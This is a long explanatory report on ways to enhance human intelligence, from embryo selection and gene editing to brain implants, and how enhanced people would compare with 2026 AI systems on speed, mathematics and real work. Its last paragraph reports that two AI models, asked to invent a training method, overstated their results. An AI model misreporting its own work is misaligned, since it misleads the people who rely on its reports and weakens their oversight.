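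Since then, *High fidelity human chromosome transfer and elimination* (Petris, 2025) has described moving a human chromosome into an "assembly" cell, altering it there, and using it to replace the matching chromosome in another human cell with little genetic damage. The experiment handled one chromosome at a time in cultured cells, whereas producing a child this way would require up to 46 replacements without a serious error.

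### From a good genome to a healthy baby

A cell with an excellent genome may still be unable to grow into a baby. Chemical marks on DNA control which genes a cell uses, and a skin cell's marks are very different from an embryo's. Some genes must also carry different marks depending on whether they came from the mother or the father. Mistakes in these marks can cause serious developmental disorders such as Angelman syndrome.

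Benson-Tilsen calls this problem epigenomic correctness and considers it the main bottleneck, ahead of polygenic scores and ways of assembling a genome. In December 2023, Sergiy Velychko at Harvard announced SuperSOX, a promising altered protein that returns adult cells to a very early, flexible state. It worked in cells from humans, monkeys, cows, pigs and mice, and in one mouse line it led to live pups where older methods had failed. However, it does not restore the marks that distinguish a mother's genes from a father's. *Superbabies* recommends testing any complete procedure in several animal species, including a large one such as monkeys, and watching the offspring for a year or more.

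Chromosome selection might avoid much of the problem by using chromosomes from real sperm or eggs, which already carry the right marks. This is the main reason Benson-Tilsen thinks the method deserves more work despite the obstacles.

### Editing many variants

Editing would change the DNA directly, most likely with CRISPR or base editors, which swap single letters. Editing already works at a few sites in a genome, but raising intelligence would require edits at far more. If each change adds at most 1% of a standard deviation, or 0.15 IQ points, a gain of 15 points takes at least 100 correct changes, and probably several hundred because most variants have smaller effects.

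Editing also requires better knowledge than selection does, because it requires knowing which variants affect intelligence. Neighbouring stretches of DNA usually pass from parent to child together, so a variant may correlate with intelligence just because it sits near one that has an effect. Selecting embryos by such a marker can still work, since they usually carry the causal variant too. Editing the marker alone would not raise intelligence, and it could do harm if the marker affects another trait.

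Visscher and colleagues modelled what gene editing could achieve against common diseases if researchers knew the right variants. In their model, ten edits would cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%, and that of schizophrenia from 1% to 0.1%. Ten edits would also lower blood pressure by about one standard deviation. They think editing tens or hundreds of variants could become technically possible in about 30 years.

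The model does not cover intelligence, and its largest effects probably would not carry over. In the model, five edits lower "bad" cholesterol by five standard deviations because a few variants lower it very strongly and almost nobody has them. No one has found common or rare variants that raise intelligence by nearly that much.

Even for disease, the predictions assume that every edited variant causes the effect linked to it. If the two most important variants for heart disease turned out to be only markers, the predicted reduction in risk would shrink from 32-fold to less than tenfold. Damage from edits in the wrong place would also accumulate. In a reply in the same issue of Nature, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), other scientists accepted that large reductions in disease risk are theoretically possible but argued that the risks of editing are considerable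 and the benefits uncertain. Because the model assumes knowledge that researchers lack, it is better evidence of what editing might eventually do than of when editing might do it.

Embryo editing is still a long way from changing a hundred sites, as a 2026 experiment at Columbia University shows. Dieter Egli's team used base editing at two sites in human embryos not intended for pregnancy. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, the embryos had no large deletions or chromosomal abnormalities, which had been common with older CRISPR methods. But they survived only when the team delivered the editor as a protein, and stopped developing when it used RNA. Most of the edited embryos were also mosaics, with the change in some cells but not others.

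### Would ten standard deviations add 50 points?

The boldest estimate comes from Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He calculates that iterated meiotic selection could raise a genome's polygenic score for IQ by more than 10 standard deviations, for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work, once someone can induce meiosis in cells that keep growing in a dish. Existing scores explain over 12% of the variance in IQ, which he rounds down to one-ninth. The square root of one-ninth gives a correlation of one-third between score and IQ, so raising the score by 10 standard deviations would raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

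Benson-Tilsen's 12% was measured in unrelated people, so his calculation includes any predictive power the score gets from family background. With the within-family correlation of 0.15 from the King's twins, the gain falls to about 22 points. With the commercial score's 0.36, it is 53 points even without correcting for noise. Accounting for family background could halve his estimate or leave it unchanged, depending on which study is right. In *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, he acknowledges that he has not evaluated the research on intelligence scores and that his estimates would shrink proportionally if the causal correlation is lower.

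A bigger uncertainty is whether the score still predicts intelligence so far outside the normal range. Among eight billion people, the highest score would be only about 6.4 standard deviations above average, so nobody has ever lived with a score of 10. The formula assumes that each extra favourable variant adds the same amount no matter how many a person already has. The King's team found no bend in this relationship, but with a few thousand people they could test it only to about three or four standard deviations.

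The predicted ability is less unusual than the genome, since about one person in 2,300 already has an IQ of 150 or more. Selective breeding also gives some reason for optimism, because breeders have pushed many traits in plants and animals far beyond the range of their wild ancestors. But in animal breeding, sick or infertile animals drop out in each generation. Iterated selection in a dish would skip this check and could build up harmful combinations of genetic variants that nobody notices until a child is born.

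For that reason, one claim in Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* looks too optimistic. He argues that genetic methods probably don't need testing from start to finish, because billions of living people already provide data on which genes raise intelligence. The argument holds up well for embryo selection, which produces genomes that the couple's children could have had by chance, but it is much weaker for a genome unlike any in the data.

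Genes with several effects add to the risk. Visscher and colleagues note that some variants protect against one disease and promote another, and that a genome edited for a large change in one trait might not produce a viable embryo. Evolution gives another reason to worry, because natural selection would probably have already spread any simple change to the brain that raised intelligence without a drawback. Benson-Tilsen replies that some of the old drawbacks no longer matter much. For example, a brain that burns more energy was a serious handicap when food was scarce but is hardly one now.

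The evidence on small changes is reassuring. In tests of the commercial score, children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention disorders and psychosis, and no more autistic symptoms. Within families, the score's links with 19 common diseases were mostly protective or too uncertain to interpret. In a discussion under *New cause area*, a 2026 post calling for more work on human intelligence, Benson-Tilsen mentions a slight positive correlation between intelligence and autism and suggests that parents could select against autism risk at the same time. This would leave less room to select for intelligence, and would help only with side effects that researchers already know about and can predict from genes.

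Even if all the assumptions hold, 50 points is less than half of what Benson-Tilsen wants, which is many people seven standard deviations, or 105 points, above average. With a score that explains 12% of the variance, most of the variation still comes from other genes, upbringing and luck, so the IQs of children expected to average 150 would have a standard deviation of about 14 points. On a bell curve, roughly one in 20,000 of these children would be seven standard deviations above the population average, compared with a natural rate of about one in a trillion. The plan would therefore need very large numbers of children as well as a method that works.

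### What is on sale and what is legal

Companies have sold embryo screening for disease for years, and some American companies now include intelligence. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that Nucleus screens embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and offers predictions of height, body mass index, eye colour and intelligence. Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's investment firm, backs the company. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) says professional organisations have called the promise of smarter and healthier children premature and reckless.

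Companies that want to edit embryos are newer. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who left Oregon Health & Science University to help launch e184 Repro, told Undark (2026) that in six years he had seen no sign of anyone pushing the technology towards clinical use until several companies appeared in 2025. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company testing ways to repair disease-causing genes.

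None of these companies is known to be editing embryos for intelligence, but the businesses overlap. Genomic Prediction, an embryo-screening company, helped fund the Columbia experiment. Nucleus announced plans to bring such techniques into clinics as part of a "Genetic Optimization" stack, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos*. Egli opposes using his method for enhancement because its toxicity "is not justified when you don't address a medical need".

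Clinics in the United States can legally sell embryo selection for intelligence, but according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Briefly Noted*, scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit making children from edited embryos, eggs or sperm. He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, spent three years in prison. For three decades, the US Congress has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, with narrow exceptions, but privately funded laboratories can do this research. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) argue against any reproductive use for at least another ten years, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved ethical questions.

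Iterated selection does not fit neatly into these rules. It does not require deliberate changes to DNA sequences, but it would depend on lab-made eggs and sperm or on embryos grown from reprogrammed cells, and regulators would have to decide whether those are safe.

### Waiting for the children to grow up

The children still have to grow up before they can do research, however quickly the science moves. A commenter on *New cause area* thought 20 to 25 years was more realistic than Benson-Tilsen's minimum of 15 or 20. Fifteen years fits a mathematical prodigy, and 25 fits someone who has just finished a PhD. The table assumes that each method is first used at the date shown and adds a year for treatment and pregnancy.

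| Method | First use | Children reach 15 | Children reach 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among ten embryos | End of 2026 | 2042 | 2052 |
| Strong selection, at the end of the two decades Benson-Tilsen considers plausible | 2045 | 2061 | 2071 |
| Editing tens or hundreds of variants, on Visscher and colleagues' estimate | 2055 | 2071 | 2081 |

The dates for the stronger methods may be too early for large numbers of children. Parents and regulators would probably want to see how the first few children turned out before the methods were used more widely. In the King's study, the score's correlation with intelligence among unrelated people was 0.20 in childhood and reached 0.30 only in adulthood, so testing the children at age seven would probably understate the eventual gain. Even waiting until then would delay most of the births to the following decade.

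## Experiments on enhancing adult brains

Adults can use a gain in ability straight away, unlike children born with improved genes, who must first grow up. So far, stimulant drugs, mental exercises and electrical stimulation have had only slight effects on particular tests, and each extra year of schooling raises scores by a few IQ points. Brain implants and gene editing might eventually do much more, but nobody has yet shown that either can make a healthy person more intelligent.

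### Drugs, training, stimulation and schooling

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) for attention disorders and modafinil for excessive sleepiness, and some healthy people take them to study or work. In 2020, Roberts and colleagues pooled 47 studies that compared these drugs or dextroamphetamine with a placebo in healthy, rested adults. Methylphenidate improved test performance by 0.21 standard deviations (SD), mostly through better recall, attention and self-control. Modafinil improved it by 0.12 SD, and dextroamphetamine had no clear effect. These gains would equal about 3 IQ points for methylphenidate and 2 for modafinil, but the tests measured narrow skills in the hours after a dose.

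The drugs may even worsen performance on harder problems. In 2023, Bowman and colleagues asked 40 volunteers to fill an imaginary knapsack with the most valuable items they could without exceeding a weight limit. On all three drugs, people spent longer and tried more combinations than on a placebo, but ended up with less valuable knapsacks. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs, which makes the drugs less promising for enhancing the most capable researchers.

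Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at once. A common exercise for training it is n-back, in which people watch a sequence and respond whenever an item matches the one a set number of steps earlier. In 2015, Au and colleagues found across 20 studies that n-back training raised scores on reasoning tests by 0.24 SD, or nearly 4 IQ points. In a larger review of 145 comparisons the next year, Melby-Lervåg and colleagues found that people improved at tasks similar to the training, but found no convincing gains in reasoning, reading or arithmetic when the control group also did some activity. This suggests that much of the earlier gain came from motivation and expectation.

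The evidence for stimulating the brain through the scalp is mixed. Horvath and colleagues (2015) pooled experiments that passed a weak, steady current through healthy people's heads in a single session, and none of their 59 analyses showed a significant effect. Many of these combined only a few small studies, so they could have missed real effects. Alternating currents look more promising. In a trial of 150 people aged 65 to 88, Grover and colleagues (2022) found that stimulation for 20 minutes a day over four days improved memory for word lists for at least a month. Magnetic pulses have a weaker record. Wang and colleagues (2014) reported that five days of pulses helped 16 people remember pairs of faces and words, but a larger experiment by Hendrikse and colleagues (2020) found no effect on this kind of memory.

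Schooling has the best evidence. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raised IQ scores by 1 to 5 points, and that the effects lasted into old age. Brighter children tend to stay in school longer, which could produce a misleading correlation, but the gain was still about 2 points a year where a change in the law forced children to stay. These results mostly concern children and teenagers, and the people most likely to work on difficult research have already had 20 years of education.

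### What a higher test score means

People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and psychologists call whatever the tests share general intelligence. A treatment that raised it should improve performance on many different tests, including unfamiliar ones, and the improvement should last as long as the treatment does. A gain on one test may only mean that the person has become better at that test. In a 2007 review of 107 samples, Hausknecht and colleagues found that taking an ability test a second time raised scores by about 0.26 standard deviations, or 4 IQ points. That is as large as the gain Au's team found from weeks of training.

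Even the gains from schooling may be narrower than they look. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) studied 1,091 Scots who took an intelligence test at age 11 and a set of tests at about 70. The results best fitted a model in which education improved particular skills without raising general intelligence. Such skills are valuable, as is a drug that keeps a tired person alert, but neither is likely to help someone understand an idea that was previously beyond them, which is the goal of strong enhancement.

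### What implants can do

Brain-computer interfaces use software called a decoder to translate neurons' signals into commands. The table lists several devices that companies have tested in people.

| Device | Electrodes | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | 1,024 | On 64 flexible threads in the cortex |
| Precision Neuroscience Layer 7 | 1,024 | On a film covering part of the cortex |
| Paradromics Connexus | 421 | On fine wires in the cortex |
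| Blackrock Utah array | About 100 | On stiff needles in the cortex |
| Synchron Stentrode | 16 | In a blood vessel beside the cortex |

Researchers often measure the speed of these devices in bits per second. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one square out of 900 conveys almost 10 bits. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) cites an implant that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, and another that decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute. Counted the same way, the speech implant conveyed about 5 bits a second.

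Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, put its first implant in a patient in January 2024. Vance's *The Merge* profiles the patient, Noland Arbaugh, who uses it to move a computer cursor. About 85% of the electrode threads slipped out of place within weeks, but Neuralink's engineers rewrote the decoder and Arbaugh later reached 8 bits a second. If he could do that with roughly 150 working electrodes, their number was probably not the main limit on his speed.

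By October 2026 Neuralink had reported a record of 11.32 bits a second for cursor control, according to Antipov (2026) in *Рекорд мозга* ("Brain record"). It had trained its decoder on 50,000 hours of brain signals, according to Jin (2026) in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* ("The cursor has learned to 'teleport', and its speed is higher than healthy people's"). The cursor can now jump to a target without crossing the screen, and the decoder takes much less time to set up.

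That is plausible for this task. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second with an ordinary mouse, and less than 0.5 with a headband that requires no surgery. But Neuralink used a different task and formula, so these figures don't show that its patient is twice as fast as a mouse user. Other laboratory tests of quick, accurate movement have found 10 to 12 bits a second in healthy people, about the same as the new record.

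Speech is the other main goal. *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* (Myle) reports that the implant in Neuralink's VOICE trial turns imagined speech into audible words in a version of the patient's pre-illness voice. *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* (Moran, 2026) describes people with paralysis using such systems at home, at speeds approaching normal conversation.

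Implants can also send signals into the nervous system. In 2025, Holz and colleagues reported a trial of Science Corporation's retinal implant, which has 378 light-sensitive pixels, in people who had lost their central vision. Of the 32 patients who completed a year, 26 could see meaningfully better. Earlier retinal implants had performed so poorly that their makers went out of business.

All these devices restore a function that the brain can already perform. A paralysed person's motor cortex still produces commands to move, so engineers only have to decode them and use them to control a device. They can also tell at once whether a cursor went where the person wanted. But nobody knows which signals to add, or where, to make somebody better at mathematics. There may be no existing pattern to copy, and it could take months to find out whether an attempt had worked.

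Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, raises a related objection to uploading skills. A pianist's brain activity depends on the pianist's own hands, muscles, hearing and years of correcting mistakes, so it would not make sense in another person's brain. Jiang thinks stimulation could help someone learn faster, but the person would still have to practise. The argument is convincing for physical skills, but Jiang leaves open whether it applies to purely factual knowledge.

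### The estimate of 10 bits a second

Musk has said that the purpose of Neuralink is to let people live in symbiosis with AI, and that "we have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow to communicate through. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, argue that fingers are not the problem, because they estimate that people take in, think about and act on information at only about 10 bits a second.

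Typing shows how they reach this figure. An expert types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit of information, which gives 10 bits a second. The calculation leaves out how hard the typist hits each key, because that does not change the text.

To check whether finger speed was the limit, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and a record holder memorised one in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second, not counting the time spent turning the cube. Memory champions memorise the order of a pack of cards at about 18 bits a second. The cells of one eye can send more than a billion bits a second, so the brain discards nearly all of what it receives.

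The figure of 10 bits a second is a rough average. Their table runs from about 5 for memorising binary digits to 28–45 for reading and 30–50 for recognising objects. It also gives two figures for speech, 13 and 39, which differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how predictable speech is. The higher figure is calculated as if each syllable could be predicted only from the one before it, but a real listener can also use the meaning of the sentence. Even 50 bits a second would be tiny compared with what an electronic connection can carry.

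Some scientists accept the estimate but limit its scope. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Walking requires constant adjustments to dozens of muscles, but the estimate counts only the choice of where to go.

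The most detailed reply comes from Matt Angle, who runs the implant maker Paradromics and so has a commercial interest in the answer. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he accepts a limit of 10 to 50 bits a second for tasks but still wants implants to record far more. He compares them to a speed camera, which needs a detailed photograph to read a number plate even though the number contains very little data. He also argues that people want to feel a movement and see a view, not just choose an action and hear a description. Recording 14 joint groups ten times a second, each in one of ten positions, would take about 465 bits a second.

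Angle's reply is a good reason to build better implants for patients, but it does not support Musk's hope of faster thinking. Angle himself says the estimate seems to undermine stories of transcendence through brain-computer interfaces. Jiang is more cautious than Zheng and Meister, and notes that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies. People might have a faster inner stream of plans that no current test can detect. But an implant that decoded it would have to wait for the user to confirm which of many half-formed thoughts they meant to express. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

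Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, and Neuralink's best user so far has reached 11.32. A record well above 50 would be strong evidence against their estimate, provided the person, not the prediction software, made the choices.

The estimate is a poor measure of intelligence, though. A typical chess position has around 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys about 5 bits, whether the player is a beginner or a world champion. The champion plays better because of the processing the brain does before the move. An implant that only sped up input and output would not improve that processing, but a device that did might make someone much more capable at the same 10 bits a second.

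### Linking brain areas artificially

Benson-Tilsen has proposed a device of that kind, with millions of electrodes in several brain areas. It would read signals from neurons in one area and send them by wire to neurons in another. Engineers would not need to understand the signals, because the neurons might learn to use the new connections by themselves, as they do with natural ones. White matter, the long insulated fibres that connect distant parts of the brain, makes up about half of the human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's. He takes this as evidence that long-range communication matters a lot for thinking.

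The main obstacle is the number of connections. Benson-Tilsen estimated in 2024 that implants provide fewer than 10,000 and that a major effect on problem-solving would probably need more than a million. Going from Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes to a million would require three tenfold increases, and he says in the *FAQ* that each may take several years of research. If each took three to five years, implants would reach a million connections in 9 to 15 years. Testing whether they made people smarter would take additional time.

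The million is a guess, and it could easily be too low. The corpus callosum, which connects the brain's two halves, has about 200 million fibres, so a million new ones would add half a percent. Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy, and the patient's IQ usually changes little. This is a reason to doubt that a million extra connections would have a dramatic effect, though they might still be useful, especially between areas that have few.

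Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. Even if each of a million electrodes killed 100 neurons, only about 0.1% of the brain's neurons would be lost, but the losses would be in the areas the device was meant to improve. Using so many electrodes would also make bleeding, scarring and infection much more likely. Wires carry signals in only one direction at a time, whereas the two sides of a synapse often regulate each other, which may be important for learning.

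Living tissue might avoid some of these problems. In November 2026, Neuralink received a US patent on an interface made of neurons grown outside the body, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). Surgeons would lay the neurons on the surface of the cortex, and the neurons would grow into the brain, where they could form ordinary synapses. Electrodes or a camera would read their activity, and light would stimulate them. No wires would have to enter the brain. Two of the twelve inventors, Max Hodak and Alan Mardinly, left to found Science Corporation in 2021. A patent need not show that the idea works in people.

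Benson-Tilsen also suggests connecting two people's brains. He thinks this might need about a hundredth as many connections, which would make it the easiest version to try. But two people can already exchange complex ideas by talking, and he admits that a direct link might not make them much better at solving difficult problems.

### Editing the genes of adult neurons

Adult gene editing would change the DNA in existing brain cells. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (GeneSmith and Kman, 2023) proposes editing hundreds or thousands of variants that polygenic scores link to intelligence. The two pseudonymous writers chose adults partly because they feared AGI might arrive too soon for embryo selection to help.

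Their preferred delivery method resembles an mRNA vaccine. Doctors would inject tiny bubbles of fat into the bloodstream, each carrying instructions for making an editing protein and a guide that directs the protein to the right place in the DNA. A brain cell that absorbed a bubble would make the protein, which would edit the cell's genes and then break down. Viruses are an alternative that enters cells more easily, but the immune system learns to attack them, so a second dose may fail.

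The bubbles would have to reach most of the brain's roughly 200 billion cells. By default, most of them end up in the liver, and the blood-brain barrier, a tightly sealed lining in the brain's blood vessels, keeps out many of the rest. GeneSmith and Kman point to an experiment that got bubbles through the barrier by coating them with a molecule called angiopep-2, but those bubbles delivered a cancer drug to supporting cells, not gene editors to neurons. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby with a rare metabolic disease several doses of a gene editor in fat bubbles, which shows that repeated treatment is possible, though the target was the liver, the easiest organ to reach.

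Each cell would also need a great many edits. The most that GeneSmith and Kman found in human cells was 31 distinct edits at once with base editors and three with prime editors, which can rewrite short stretches of DNA. Both results came from a type of laboratory cell that is unusually easy to edit. Another team made eight prime edits at once in wheat plants. A student made several thousand edits in one cell, but only by targeting a gene with several thousand copies. Different neurons would receive different sets of edits, but GeneSmith and Kman think the brain could probably tolerate this, since an average neuron already has about 1,500 random mutations by age 45. Random mutations mostly hit unimportant DNA, though, while these edits would target DNA that affects how the brain works.

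The biggest uncertainty is whether the edits would do anything in an adult. Many genes help build the brain and then go quiet. The activity of one gene involved in the movement of young neurons falls about 80-fold between the middle of pregnancy and age 27, so editing it in an adult would probably have no effect. Other genes stay active throughout life, including many that maintain synapses, and about 84% of all genes are active somewhere in the adult brain. GeneSmith and Kman guess that an average edit would have half the effect it has in an embryo. They multiply this by their estimates for the other losses:

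0.5 (edits that succeed) × 0.5 (effect in adults) × 0.9 (variants the tools can reach) × 0.98 (variants safe to edit) × 0.95 (after accidental damage) ≈ 0.21

An adult would therefore get 21% of the benefit an embryo would. With the genetic data available in 2023, their model put the maximum gain at about 30 IQ points for an embryo and about 6 for an adult. With 2,500 edits and data from three million people, the model predicts a gain of more than 100 points for an adult.

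That last prediction is not believable, because the same edits would add more than 470 points in an embryo, far beyond the range where we can expect genetic effects to simply add up. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for adults is 2 to 3 SD, or 30 to 45 points, and even this relies on a guess that edits in adults have half the effect they would have in embryos. If the true figure were 5%, a predicted gain of 45 points would shrink to 4.5. Brain structure probably matters a great deal for intelligence, and changing a gene's activity in an adult does not rebuild the structures it helped build in childhood, so a figure well below half seems more likely.

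GeneSmith and Kman planned to start with cultured cells, then treat mice and then cows. They chose cows because breeders already have good genetic scores for milk production. A change in an adult cow's milk would be the first real evidence that editing many genes works after birth. They gave themselves a 10% chance of having something ready for human testing within five years, by the end of 2028. By February 2025, in *How to Make Superbabies*, they were arguing for editing embryos.

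### Whether adult methods would be faster

Benson-Tilsen agrees that adult enhancement would be better if it came sooner, but he expects it to take decades. Nobody knows which change to an adult brain would make it more intelligent, so researchers would have to try many. Each attempt could take months or years, because they would have to develop the method and then wait for the person to learn new ways of thinking. Volunteers improve at intelligence tests through practice, which makes small gains from a treatment hard to detect. Animal experiments can show whether a treatment is safe but not whether it would help a person with philosophy or mathematics. Researchers would also have to do many of the experiments in sequence, since each would depend on the results of the last.

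In Benson-Tilsen's view, germline methods avoid much of this because the genetic data already exist and biologists can study most of the remaining problems quickly in cells. A developing brain can also adjust to a genetic change in ways that an adult brain cannot. He says he would probably join an adult programme if it had funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which could pay for several lines of research at once. He also says he could "easily be wrong" about adult methods.

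The strongest argument for enhancing adults is that it could save time. If strong embryo selection becomes available in 2045, the first children will turn 15 in 2061. An adult programme that began in 2027 would have 34 years to beat that date, enough for 17 two-year rounds of experiments or eight four-year rounds, so it could fail many times and still finish first. Success would also help immediately, because the first people to benefit could be experienced scientists, including those working on the next version. Adults can also consent to the procedure, unlike embryos.

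Adult research also has more funding than Benson-Tilsen suggests when he describes implants and brain editing as niche products. Neuralink raised $650 million in 2025 to develop implants for patients. Companies that want to treat Huntington's disease need to deliver gene editors to the brain, and enhancement could use the same delivery methods. His point about missing data only partly applies to gene editing, because adult editing would rely on the same genetic studies as embryo editing. Adult editing still lacks evidence that edits made after birth work, but the cow experiment could provide some within a few years.

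This argument supports running the experiments more strongly than it supports expecting them to succeed. Seventeen rounds help only if researchers learn something from each one about how to raise intelligence, and they may never learn that from medical work on paralysis or Huntington's disease. Regulators accept brain surgery for a paralysed person who could regain speech, but would probably demand much stronger evidence before allowing it for a healthy scientist. Adult methods could therefore produce results first if one of them works, but germline methods are more likely to work eventually.

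## Enhanced people and AI systems compared

If one of these methods works, the people it produces will have to work alongside AI or compete with it. AI systems already write far faster than any person, run in thousands of copies and improve within months, and they have solved mathematical problems that the best human experts had failed to solve. But in late 2026 they still did worse than ordinary professionals at much open-ended work and could not reliably tell good work from bad.

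### Speed and numbers

A typical adult reads about 240 words a minute, and an expert typist types about 120. An enhanced person would have better thoughts but probably wouldn't read or communicate much faster, especially if people can act on only about 10 bits of information a second, as Zheng and Meister estimate.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased AI model, which could run code and message one another, found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

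The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or roughly 87 billion words, which would take one person 3,000 years to read full-time. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, their combined time equals 440 working years, and each wrote 27 words a second, about seven times as fast as a person reads.

They were also cheap. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. At that price, 130 billion tokens would cost $5.2 million, or about $6 for each hour an agent worked, not counting the text the agents read. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the actual cost in the "millions of dollars". By comparison, an hour of an emulated person's thought would cost about $40,000 at human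 speed.

Word counts exaggerate the difference, because a mathematician can drop a bad idea without writing it down, while the agents wrote theirs out at length. Ten thousand copies of one model are also less varied than 10,000 people, since they share the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. OpenAI's staff had to push groups of agents towards different approaches.

The agents did the mathematics, but the staff made other important decisions about where to direct the effort. They gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff responded by moving agents over from other famous problems, showing them the Euler solution and passing the most useful ideas between groups.

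The agents' originality is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the same problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, but that its Euler proof used a quite different one. OpenAI denies having seen the pair's work, though it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. If the central idea came from people, the result is weaker evidence of the agents' originality but equally good evidence of their speed.

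A single copy of a top model can be slow. According to O'Shei, Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes per task on a standard set of tests and more than four minutes to produce its first word. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes for a typical task on a test of computer use, down from 75 for an earlier model. A person can answer a simple question in under a second. Smaller AI models also respond quickly, but the strongest ones get most of their advantage from working in large numbers without rest.

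Enhanced people would be few compared with AI systems. Even if a germline method produced children with an average IQ of 150, only about one in 20,000 of them would reach the level Benson-Tilsen hopes for, and nobody could copy that person.

### Where AI beats experts and where it doesn't

FrontierMath is a set of original research-level mathematics problems that specialists wrote for the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro that autumn, and Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% the following spring. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to Latent Space.

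These scores should be read with caution for two reasons. First, in June 2026 Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems, so earlier models may have lost marks for correct answers. This could explain part of the rise in scores, but not most of it. Second, OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved a larger share of the 20 problems Epoch held back (55%) than of those 28 (25%), so prior access does not seem to explain its score.

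ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to fluid intelligence. Players must discover the rules of small game worlds without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. These results are some evidence against Benson-Tilsen's view that models mostly absorb what people have already worked out. He could fairly answer that learning the fixed rules of a small game is very different from inventing a new field of science.

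Results on ordinary work are much worse. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards that apply to employees. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgement. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

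The next round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), included newer models, but none of the six models met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had difficulty picking out the main findings. However, two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

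There is a similar gap in freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test built from real paid projects in fields such as architecture, video and web design. Human judges rated Claude Fable 5's work as at least equal to the professional's in 15.8% of projects. The best score when the test appeared was 2.5%.

AI was also weak at inventing new methods for AI research. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human-invented one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results.

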